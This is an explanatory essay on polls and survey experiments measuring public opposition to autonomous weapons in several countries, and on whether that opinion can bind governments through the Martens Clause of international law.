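# Public opinion on autonomous weapons and its influence on militaries

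## What people say when asked about autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. People still build it, send it out and switch it on, but nobody picks the particular vehicle, building or person that it strikes. A remote-controlled armed drone, by contrast, has a human pilot who chooses the target.

Since 2013–14, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can hold up an agreement. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reported that Russia did this in November 2018, when most states at the meeting wanted to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Midway through the CCW's review conference in November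 2026, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Campaigners cite polls to argue that governments resisting a treaty are out of step with their citizens. They also cite them because the law of war appeals to "public conscience", which polls might help to measure.

Most of those polls measure baseline opposition, the share of people who oppose autonomous weapons when the pollster gives them no scenario or added information.

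### Carpenter's survey and the Ipsos series

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran an early survey in 2013 and published the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on age, race, party, military status and several other traits. She directed their attention to future autonomous weapons rather than drones. 55% opposed the weapons, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed, while 26% were in favour (10% strongly) and 18% were not sure. In response to a second question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

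Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Many of the "not sure" respondents leaned against autonomous weapons. One had no firm opinion but thought such weapons "dangerous enough with a human controller, let alone a robot". Another was opposed pending more information and mentioned the Terminator. In the half of the answers she had coded by then, supporters' most common reason was force protection, the hope that the machines would keep US troops out of danger.

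Military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did, and active-duty troops opposed them most. The active-duty result is weak evidence, because a matched sample of 1,000 Americans contains only a handful of people on active duty. The wider military group is larger, and its opposition fits poorly with the supporters' main argument.

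Carpenter's survey covered one country. The main international source is the market research company Ipsos, which polled online in 2017 and then twice more for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", and that these weapons differed from current drones. They then said how they felt about the use of such weapons in war.

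| Fieldwork | Countries | Respondents | Oppose | Support | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 11,500 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 18,795 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 20,505 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

Human Rights Watch took the rise from 56% to 61% as a sign that public sentiment was "hardening". There is an obvious problem with that, which is that the two averages cover different countries. Ipsos added Colombia (73% opposed), the Netherlands (68%) and Israel (41%) in 2018, and new members can move an average even if nobody anywhere has changed their mind. In this case they didn't. From the country results in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* (2019), a simple average over the 23 countries common to both years also comes to 61%. (Even the figure of 23 is slightly uncertain. The list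 in Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, the 2017 release, has 24 names, the extra one being Saudi Arabia. One country in 24 is unlikely to shift the average by more than a point or two.)

The rise remains after accounting for the change of countries, but it is concentrated in a few of them. Opposition went up by 24 percentage points in China, 21 in Turkey, 13 each in France, Poland and Hungary, and 12 in South Korea. Those six countries account for about four points of the five-point rise. Opposition fell in nine of the 23 countries, though mostly by a point or two. Human Rights Watch noted that Ipsos had slightly revised the question between the two polls. A 24-point change in under two years, on a weapon few people had reason to think about, could easily be due as much to the wording or the panel of respondents as to a real change in opinion.

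Between the 2018 poll and the next one, in 2020–21, opposition fell from 60% to 53% in China and from 59% to 47% in France. Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* reports that it rose by 16 points in Brazil, 12 in Israel and 11 in Japan. The average stayed the same (the campaign gives it as 62%, Ipsos as 61%), so roughly three in five is a fair summary for this set of countries and this question, but the result for any one country in any one year is much less reliable.

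India has remained the exception, with support at 60% in 2017, 50% in 2018 and 56% in 2020–21. Israel was evenly split in 2018, at 41% each way, but 53% of Israelis were opposed in 2020–21. Ipsos cautions that its Indian sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole. The same is true of its Turkish sample, yet Turkey was among the most opposed countries in both 2018 and 2020–21, so a well-off online panel doesn't produce approval by itself.

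Ipsos asked opponents of autonomous weapons which of several concerns they shared, and they could choose more than one. In 2020–21, 66% agreed that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% thought the weapons would be unaccountable, 42% worried about technical failures and 24% believed the weapons would be illegal. The 66% who chose the moral concern were about 40% of everyone interviewed. The 2018 results were almost the same. Human Rights Watch presented these as opponents' main concerns, which overstates the findings a little because Ipsos did not ask people to rank them.

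Polls find more support for a ban on autonomous weapons than opposition to the weapons themselves. In October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work towards an international ban, and 73% said it should (Human Rights Watch, 2019). The campaign paid for that poll too. A year earlier, opposition to the weapons averaged about 67% in the six of those countries that Ipsos had covered. A ban on every country's weapons is easier to favour than giving up your own country's, though part of the gap may be because the two averages cover different sets of countries.

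Ipsos polled on the subject again in September and October 2024, this time for Lex International, interviewing 20,025 adults in 27 countries about the development and use of autonomous weapons. The announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (Ipsos, 2024), describes the method but gives no percentages, so the table doesn't include this poll.

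### Autonomous weapons among other uses of military AI

All of these polls covered autonomous weapons in isolation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covered them alongside other military uses of AI. Its online survey ran from late January to early March 2026 and included 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses are non-lethal and three involve lethal force, and within each set the machine makes progressively more of the decisions.

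| What the AI does | Average of the nine countries | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.27 | 5.04 (Finland) | 5.50 (China) |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 (UK) | 5.47 (China) |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.71 (UK) | 5.52 (China) |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.67 (UK) | 5.41 (China) |
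| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.45 (UK) | 5.40 (China) |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 3.89 (UK) | 5.06 (Taiwan) |

The autonomous weapon, in the last row, got the lowest rating of the six in every country, but only the British average falls below 4, the middle of the scale. People in these countries do not reject military AI in general, and on this measure most of the nine publics lean slightly towards accepting the autonomous weapon too.

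The Ipsos question and the one from Jungherr and colleagues are too different to show whether opinion has softened since 2021, when three in five respondents were opposed, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine. Ipsos raised moral implications in the preamble to its question. Jungherr and colleagues described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", which is about as acceptable as an autonomous weapon can sound, and they expect that an offensive version would provoke more principled objection.

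Their own data show how much the description matters. The same respondents rated their agreement with the statement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The average was 6.05 out of 7 for Americans, 6.09 for the Spanish and 6.13 for the British. Anyone who fully meant that should have rated the autonomous defence system at or near 1, but the averages were 4.31, 4.87 and 3.89 respectively. Many people evidently agree with the principle but don't apply it, or don't notice that it applies.

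The averages may also slightly overstate approval of the technology, because they leave out some of the people most likely to object. About 1,100 of the 9,000 respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess", an answer far more common in France than in China. People more strongly opposed on principle were more likely to be in this group.

The strongest predictor of support for military uses of AI is the belief that AI will benefit society, for instance by expanding the economy or helping governments plan. Jungherr and colleagues estimate that each extra point on their seven-point scale of AI benefits goes with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness (readiness to see military force as legitimate or necessary). Worry about AI's risks goes with slightly *more* support, the opposite of what they had predicted.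 One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is dangerous may conclude that their own side can't do without it, but this can't be tested with the survey's data.

Principled opposition to machines that kill has no detectable link with support for the six uses taken together. The three researchers did find a link in an analysis they added afterwards, which looked at the autonomous weapon alone. People one standard deviation higher in principled opposition rate the weapon 0.17 points lower, while people one standard deviation higher in belief in AI's benefits rate it 0.74 points higher. The moral objection is therefore real and fairly specific to autonomous weapons, but general feelings about AI predict a person's answer better than either that objection or nationality does. Only about 5% of the variation in support lies between countries.

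### The American polls of 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans about autonomous weapons in February and March 2026, when a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had put the subject in the news. The share who gave the more restrictive answer ranged from 51% to 79% in polls taken less than a month apart. Differences in question wording explain much of that range.

Support is highest for broad principles. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. Less than two weeks later, Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible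 Innovation, an advocacy group that wants limits on military AI, and 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment".

The next question in that second poll, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), asked whether AI weapons should *ever* be allowed to decide on their own to take a life. Fifty-seven percent disagreed, 29% agreed and 14% were not sure. That 57% is 18 points below the 75% of the same respondents who took the restrictive side on the previous question. The word "ever" probably explains some of the drop, since a respondent who can imagine one acceptable case has to agree. The group's press release, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), gives the 75% but omits the 29%. Another question combined safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully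 autonomous weapons. Two-thirds said yes, but the result doesn't show which of the two they had in mind.

ITIF's poll, unlike most, also separated building the weapons from using them. Some 49% would research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, 21% would develop and deploy them, and 13% opposed even the research. In total, 62% opposed deployment, close to the Ipsos figure for opposition. But when a statement mentioned enemies who might use such weapons first, 71% agreed that the United States should research *and develop* them. In an earlier poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Gallup also describes support as conditional on other nations developing them first. A government could cite these results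 to justify building autonomous weapons and keeping them in reserve.

The lowest figure comes from the poll with no outside sponsor, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 randomly dialled adults by telephone, while most of the other polls used online panels. Of those interviewed, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. This isn't quite a question about autonomous weapons, because a human might still approve each target.

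The Ipsos and Quinnipiac polls found opposite age gaps. In the 2020–21 Ipsos poll, opposition rose from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those aged 50 to 74. Quinnipiac found Generation Z opposed by 69% to 24%, and the oldest Americans in favour by 47% to 32%. The nine-country study also found older people somewhat more supportive of military AI, once other attitudes were held constant. Perhaps young people who once found autonomous weapons futuristic now associate AI with a threat to their job prospects, since 81% of Generation Z told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs. Or the difference may be due entirely to the questions. It is hard to know, because no one has asked the same question across the whole period.

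Two more March polls concern the rights of AI companies, not views on the weapons themselves. YouGov (2026), polling with *The Economist*, found that 44% thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them however it wants. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 42% of registered voters would leave the decision to the company and 17% to the military. When Change Research described the actual dispute and named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4% and Republicans with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The parties were level on the ITIF question about human control, but their agreement on that principle did not carry over to a dispute in which a politician was named.

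### What a bare question leaves mixed together

People who say they oppose autonomous weapons may object to a machine choosing whom to kill, or they may dislike weapons or war in general and would also oppose a new bomber. The Ipsos results don show which objection people have, because Ipsos didn't ask a matching question about a similar weapon with a human in charge. The Open Roboethics initiative asked about both autonomous and remotely operated weapons, in 14 languages, but its roughly 1,000 participants were not a representative sample of their countries.

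In the nine-country study, ratings averaged across countries were about 0.2 points lower on the seven-point scale for the two lethal uses that stop short of full autonomy than for the three non-lethal uses. They were another 0.4 points lower for a system that destroys enemy units by itself than for one that suggests attack options. This suggests that autonomy adds to people's dislike of killing, but the evidence is rough because the six descriptions also differ in other ways.

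Answers about autonomous weapons also reflect general unease about AI. When Morning Consult asked how concerned people were about six potential uses of AI, 54% were "very concerned" about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. The share who were very concerned about each of the other five, which included misinformation and online tracking, was between 53% and 56%.

Some respondents probably had no opinion until the pollster called. In the 2020–21 Ipsos poll, 30% of French respondents and 29% of Japanese respondents were unsure. In ITIF's poll, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute that prompted it. Most people in that position still answer, but they have to base their answers on whatever comes to mind, such as the pollster's preamble, a film or their opinion of chatbots. One of Carpenter's respondents, who had ticked "not sure", said they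 didn't know enough to have a fully formed opinion, but added that it "sounds like something I would oppose".

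## How firmly the opposition is held

People may not keep an opinion they formed within seconds of hearing a pollster's question. An opinion's elasticity is how far it moves when the described facts change. Researchers measure it with survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different facts or wordings, so any difference between the groups' answers comes from what they read.

How much an opinion ought to change depends on the reason for it. Some objections to autonomous weapons are contingent, meaning that better technology could remove them. The fear that the weapons will mistake farmers for fighters is one example. The belief that no machine should decide to kill a person is non-contingent, because it would survive any improvement. Worries about accountability could be either, depending on whether the person wants somebody to answer for wrongful deaths or wants the person truly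 at fault to do so. If most opposition is contingent, campaigners for a ban could lose public support as the weapons become more accurate.

### Horowitz's favourable scenarios

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the early polls had given people too little context. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a presentation to CCW delegates, Horowitz (2015) reported on a representative survey of 1,000 Americans from October 2014. When asked whether the United States should develop and use autonomous weapons to protect its ships, planes and bases from attack, 61% were in favour and only 13% were opposed. A year earlier, 55% had opposed the weapons in Carpenter's survey.

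Peter Asaro, a philosopher speaking for a group of academics critical of robotic weapons, objected that same week that Horowitz had confused people's views of the weapon with their desire to protect troops (Asaro, 2015, *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*). That seems right, because a respondent who says yes to defending ships may be thinking mainly of the sailors, and might have said yes just as readily to a defence system with a human operator.

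Horowitz's next study, published in *Research & Politics* in 2016, was an experiment. One group answered a bare question much like Carpenter's. In that group, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other groups first read some context, for instance that the weapons would protect US troops, or that they were or weren't more effective than the alternatives. Support was significantly higher when the context made the weapons look more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that public opposition is "contextual".

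His respondents were a convenience sample, people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country. He and Carpenter both took his baseline as confirmation of hers, which is a little generous, since opponents outnumbered supporters by 29 points in her survey and by 10 in his.

They also agreed that framing can move people's answers, and disagreed mainly about how to run the survey. Writing on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter argued that respondents will say almost anything if the question leads them to it, and that Horowitz had led them in one direction only. He offered scenarios in which the weapons save soldiers or win battles, but none in which they malfunction, kill civilians or make war more likely, although her own respondents had raised all of those fears. She pointed to Sarah Kreps' research on drone polls, many of which had assumed in the question that the strikes were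 legal and effective. Support fell when Kreps removed the assumptions, and fell further when the question brought in civilian casualties. (Carpenter also wrote that 50% of Horowitz's respondents remained strongly opposed even after the favourable information. It is hard to see how, if 48% were opposed without it.)

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that the one-sidedness was deliberate. Carpenter had already shown that most people were opposed, so Horowitz wanted to know how far that opposition extended. If it had survived the most favourable frames, he argued, that would have been unusually strong evidence of public feeling. He expected unfavourable frames to increase opposition and thought somebody should test this. He also argued that a question without framing isn't neutral, because it can't distinguish dislike of autonomy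 from dislike of weapons, and because people with little information take their views from whichever politicians and campaigners reach them first.

The design is defensible as a stress test. It shows that many people will give up their opposition under one kind of pressure, but not where opinion would settle in a real debate, where opponents would offer their own frames. Carpenter's deeper worry was that the scenarios push people to weigh costs and benefits instead of morality, and another of Horowitz's findings lends it some support. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of a lecture in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, reports that he found more support for the weapons when the question was about costs and benefits than when it was about morals, even among people who had read that the weapons would be *less* effective than human forces. If so, part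 of the shift in these experiments comes from asking people to weigh costs and benefits, not from the facts they are given.

### Labels and films

Defenders of the weapons complain that the phrase "killer robots" is a scare tactic. Carpenter tested this in her 2013 survey, as she reported in another Duck of Minerva post. Half of her 1,000 respondents read a dry description of robotic weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question, about the campaign for a ban, used "killer robots" for one half and "autonomous weapons" for the other. The wording made almost no difference to either answer. With 500 people on each side, a gap of up to about six points could be due to chance, so the label might have a small effect, but it can't explain why a majority is opposed.

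Kevin Young and Carpenter then tested whether science fiction affects opinion on autonomous weapons, in a 2018 article that they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, including several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, to test whether having the films fresh in their minds made a difference. The order had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were more opposed still if the film questions came first.

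Young and Carpenter infer that Americans have legitimate fears about the weapons themselves and that these fears have little to do with films. The first half of their finding supports this less well than they suggest, because most Americans already know the Terminator and a reminder may add nothing to an association they have had since 1984. The link with viewing habits doesn't show that films cause the opposition either, since people who seek out stories about rogue machines may already have been uneasy about machines. The two tests do establish that opposition doesn't depend on a campaigner's choice of words.

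### What happens when the machine makes fewer mistakes

People respond differently to facts about the weapon. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports the most informative experiment on this, which Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka of Charles University in Prague ran in June 2022. Their 999 American respondents, recruited online with quotas for gender and party, read about a UN-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force's commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Either drone keeps the UN troops out of danger but might hit civilians by mistake.

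This design avoids two of the problems with earlier studies. Both drones are armed and protect the troops equally, so neither a dislike of weapons nor a wish to protect troops can explain the choice between them.

The control group learned nothing more. The other four groups read that, according to data from previous operations, the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents was either the same for both drones or higher for the remote-controlled one. One of the equal-risk groups also read that officers in the chain of command would be held responsible for any unlawful killing.

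Only 7% of the control group preferred the autonomous drone, compared with 14% of the group told of equal risk, 62% of the group told of modestly unequal risk, and 67% of the last group. The last three shares are calculated from published odds ratios, each of which compares a group with the one before it. The published figures fit only if 16 of the 216 people in the control group chose the autonomous drone and 200 didn't, which makes the odds 16/200, or 0.080. Multiplying by 2.011, 10.24 and 1.241 in turn gives odds of 0.161, 1.65 and 2.04 for the other groups, and dividing each of these by one plus itself gives the share. This method gives whole numbers of people in every group, which is a good sign that the shares are right.

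| What the group read about the risk to civilians | People | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 216 | 16 | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | 28 | 14% |
| Equal, and officers will be held accountable | 189 | 31 | 16% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | 117 | 62% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | 137 | 67% |

The jump from 14% to 62% is very large for a survey experiment. The other increases are much less certain. The rise from 7% to 14% is no longer statistically significant when the researchers weight the sample to match the population or exclude people who misremembered the stated risk. The rise from 62% to 67% could easily be due to chance.

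Few people choose the autonomous drone to begin with, partly because they expect it to make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the control group's version and guessed the risks. On average, they put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. In the main experiment, most members of the control group who wanted the human pilot also gave reasons of this kind.

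Concern about accuracy can't be the main reason for the opposition, or at least not the only one. When respondents read that the two drones were equally accurate, which should have removed that concern, 86% still chose the human pilot. Perhaps they didn't believe it. Or perhaps they did, and nearly everyone prefers a human when the choice has no downside, but most will give up that preference if keeping it means more civilian deaths. In that case the preference is very widespread but quite weak, and a poll that only counts how many people hold it will miss the weakness.

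About a third of respondents still chose the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians. Some of them probably object to autonomous weapons regardless of the consequences, though others may have skimmed the numbers.

Rosendorf and his colleagues conclude that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove more reliable at telling targets from civilians. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because respondents who answered "neither" then had to pick a drone anyway. Someone could prefer the autonomous drone to a less accurate one and still want the commander to call off the strike.

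### Accountability and dignity

Promising that officers would be accountable changed almost nobody's choice (16% against 14%), and a repeat with a larger sample found no effect either. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to choose it. Only eight of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. Many people will endorse this concern when a pollster offers it, as just over half of the opponents did in the last Ipsos poll, but it doesn't determine their choice.

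Human dignity is the standard example of a non-contingent objection. The argument is that a machine treats the people it kills as data points and has no conception of what a life is worth, however accurate it becomes. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants returned to answer three questions about dignity. They said how far they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", and whether a machine that carried out executions would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods.

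People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This only weakly supports the dignity argument, partly because the result doesn't hold after weighting and partly because the second question comes close to asking directly about autonomous weapons. The link was no longer significant in the groups where the autonomous drone was more accurate. In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, yet 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. Nobody in the control group used the word "dignity", although one respondent wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". People do object on moral grounds, but "dignity", the philosophers' term for the objection, means little to them.

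### Other countries, and other countries' weapons

The results of an experiment on Americans deciding whether to bomb Boko Haram might not apply to other countries or enemies, since people may tolerate almost any weapon against terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal* (2026), therefore ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in which the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three. These findings answer the simplest objections to the American result and suggest that countries differ more in their initial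 level of support than in how people respond to evidence.

Opinion also shifts when other countries are developing the weapons. In a 2018 survey by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30% of American internet users thought AI should be developed for warfare and 39% did not. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already doing so, 45% were in favor and 25% against. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a more recent experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for autonomous weapons rises when people learn that rivals *or allies* are developing them. Fear doesn't easily explain the effect of allies. The weapons may just seem more normal once friendly countries have them.

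Someone who changes their mind because of competition from other countries may still think the weapon is wrong. In the same study, such competition had no effect on support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want their own country to keep up with others and still want a treaty that would remove the need to.

### Moral conviction and changed answers

This seems to conflict with *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026), which found in two large American surveys that moral conviction about autonomous weapons is common. Moral convictions are supposed to be firm, so it is unclear why so many people switch drones.

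Horowitz and Sarah Maxey's answer is that being moral and being non-contingent are different things. They classify people's reasoning on two dimensions, by whether it involves moral conviction and by whether it concerns the weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes. That gives four categories:

| | Concerned with outcomes | Concerned with what the weapon is |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | "It will kill innocent people" | "A machine must not decide who dies" |
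| **No moral conviction** | "It won't work" | "I don't trust robots" |

(The quotations are illustrations, not survey answers. The 2020 draft, Horowitz and Maxey's *Morally Opposed?*, built its categories from effectiveness and morality instead, and called them moral outcome, moral instinct, operational outcome and technology skeptics.)

The top left-hand category resolves much of the conflict. A person who opposes autonomous weapons because they will kill civilians has a moral conviction about protecting civilians, and may hold it passionately. Convincing evidence that the autonomous drone kills fewer civilians would make the same conviction a reason to favour the drone. Horowitz and Maxey find that some attitudes depend on outcomes, above all on the protection of civilians, which is what Rosendorf and his colleagues varied.

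The two kinds of moral reason are easy to confuse, as the written comments from Carpenter's respondents show. In an earlier article for Good Authority, she reported that three of the four most common themes among opponents were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". She rightly treats all three as moral, but a lower error rate would affect only the third.

People who object to the machine itself should not change their views at all, yet the dignity results suggest that some do. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of four applications of AI, found that most opponents of AI said their views would stay the same even if it proved beneficial. However, they were predicting their own reactions without a particular benefit to consider. Respondents who had to choose between two drones, one of which would kill more villagers, faced a harder question. Opponents could sincerely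 say that nothing would change their minds and still change them later.

People who switch to the autonomous drone in this scenario may still object to it on principle. They can believe both that it is wrong for machines to kill and that it is worse to kill more civilians than necessary. Their choice shows which belief weighs more in this case, and they may still reject the drone when the risks are close.

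### From a stated error rate to a real weapon

Respondents in these experiments read an error rate that nobody disputes. In a real war, the figure would come from the military or the manufacturer, if anyone released it, and critics would challenge how the errors were counted. Error rates also depend on where the weapon is used, and a drone that performs well in open desert may do badly in a village. The experiments therefore measure how people respond once they believe that an autonomous weapon is more accurate, but they don't measure how many people would come to believe it.

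The public would also learn of real errors as individual incidents rather than as percentages. The Patriot air-defence system, which is highly automated, has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles several times. *Algorithmic Aversion?* points out that psychologists have found people forgive mistakes by humans more readily than mistakes by machines. An earlier paper by the same three researchers at the Peace Research Center Prague, *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments* (2022), came closer to real conditions by examining how greater autonomy affects approval and blame after a strike has killed civilians. An autonomous weapon that made half as many mistakes as a human pilot would still make some, and the public would hear about those, while the lives saved would show up only in statistics.

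## Whether public opinion binds governments, in law and in politics

Public opposition could restrain a government by making autonomous weapons illegal or politically damaging. The legal argument depends on the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under the 1977 version, international law still protects civilians and fighters in cases that no treaty covers. That protection rests on custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

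### The Martens Clause argument

Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gives the fullest version of the argument. The part about public conscience has four premises:

1. The Martens Clause can make a weapon unlawful even if no treaty or custom forbids it.
2. Existing law has no specific rules for autonomous weapons, so the clause applies to them.
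3. Polls, along with the statements of experts and governments, reveal the public conscience.
4. The public conscience condemns autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that lawyers disagree about the first premise, and claims only that states must at least take conscience into account. But the claim that autonomous weapons are already illegal on grounds of conscience depends on all four premises.

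The first premise is the weakest. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, notes on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) that powerful states have usually preferred a narrow reading of the clause, in which it merely reminds them that customary law still applies. Human rights organisations often prefer a broad reading, in which conscience is itself a source of law. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a position in between, arguing that judges should use humanity and conscience to interpret rules whose meaning is in doubt.

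Human Rights Watch objects that the narrow reading makes the words "public conscience" redundant, since custom is already on the list. This is a good objection to the narrow reading, but it doesn't establish the broad one, because the words aren't redundant under Cassese's reading either. Theodor Meron, the legal scholar whose work Human Rights Watch uses to define public conscience, concluded in a 2000 article that the clause cannot outlaw a weapon by itself except in extreme cases.

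The International Court of Justice came close to testing whether the Martens Clause's appeal to public conscience can make a weapon illegal in 1996, when it gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Campaigners had sent the judges millions of signed "declarations of public conscience". Britain argued that the clause could not make the weapons illegal without a customary rule against them. Russia argued that the clause was obsolete. The court rejected Russia's view and called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but it did not use public conscience to outlaw nuclear weapons. By the president's casting vote, it found that using them would generally break the law of war, but it could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake.

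The judges also considered a series of UN General Assembly resolutions that condemned nuclear weapons. They saw the resolutions as a sign of deep concern but not as establishing a legal prohibition, because too many states had voted against them or abstained. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen dissented, and thought the clause did give considerations of humanity legal force of their own. A future court might be more willing to rule against autonomous weapons, since no country has spent decades relying on them for its survival, but such a ruling would go far beyond anything the court did in 1996.

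Campaigners have a better precedent in blinding lasers. In October 1995 the CCW states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before the weapons were in general use. Experts at a Red Cross meeting in 1991 had appealed to the Martens Clause, and one argued that "public conscience" referred to what people see as inhuman. Moral revulsion can therefore help to ban a weapon early, but here it did so by leading governments to write a treaty, which they would hardly have needed if the clause had already made the lasers illegal.

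Armies also lost little by giving up blinding lasers. They could still use lasers to find ranges and guide bombs, which mattered far more to them, and the Pentagon had renounced blinding lasers a month before the ban. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, could offer speed, numbers and resistance to jamming, and it is hard to think of an equally useful substitute for all three.

### Whether there is a gap in the law

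No treaty has rules written specifically for autonomous weapons. But commanders who use any weapon must distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that the Martens Clause is a failsafe for cases that existing law doesn't cover, and that it adds little where so many rules already apply.

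Human Rights Watch replies that these rules cover the weapons only in general terms, and that the people who drafted the Geneva Conventions could not have imagined a machine choosing its own targets. The same could be said of many inventions, and nobody thinks most of them need the clause. Autonomous weapons are different because the existing rules seem to have been written on the assumption that a person makes the judgement. Whether the rules require a person is disputed, and that dispute is the best candidate for a gap in the law. It fits Cassese's reading of the clause, in which judges consult public conscience when a rule is unclear.

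### Public opinion and public conscience

Even a judge who accepted the first two premises would need to find out what the public conscience is. Sparrow doubts that polls can show this, because the relevant public is the whole world, which nobody knows how to sample reliably. He also argues that answers depend on wording, that most people know too little about the weapons for their answers to carry much authority, and that opinion can change so fast that nobody could say from one year to the next what the law was. Polls and experiments since 2013 support his worries, especially the one about wording.

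Human Rights Watch concedes that polls are not enough evidence of public conscience, partly because respondents may not be thinking morally. It gives more weight to experts who have considered the subject at length, but choosing those experts is a problem. Its own evidence includes the 75 organisations then in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch was coordinating. Sparrow has the opposite worry, that experts on new weapons tend to come from the powerful countries developing them and to be close to the military.

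In the ICRC post, he proposes separating "the conscience of the public", which is just a sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after open and inclusive debate. He argues that having to give reasons that might convince others pushes people beyond their own interests. The definition is attractive but inconvenient for both sides, because it is hard to say when the debate has finished or who has won. A citizens' assembly that heard from engineers, officers and people who had lived under drone strikes would come closer to the public conscience than any of the polls.

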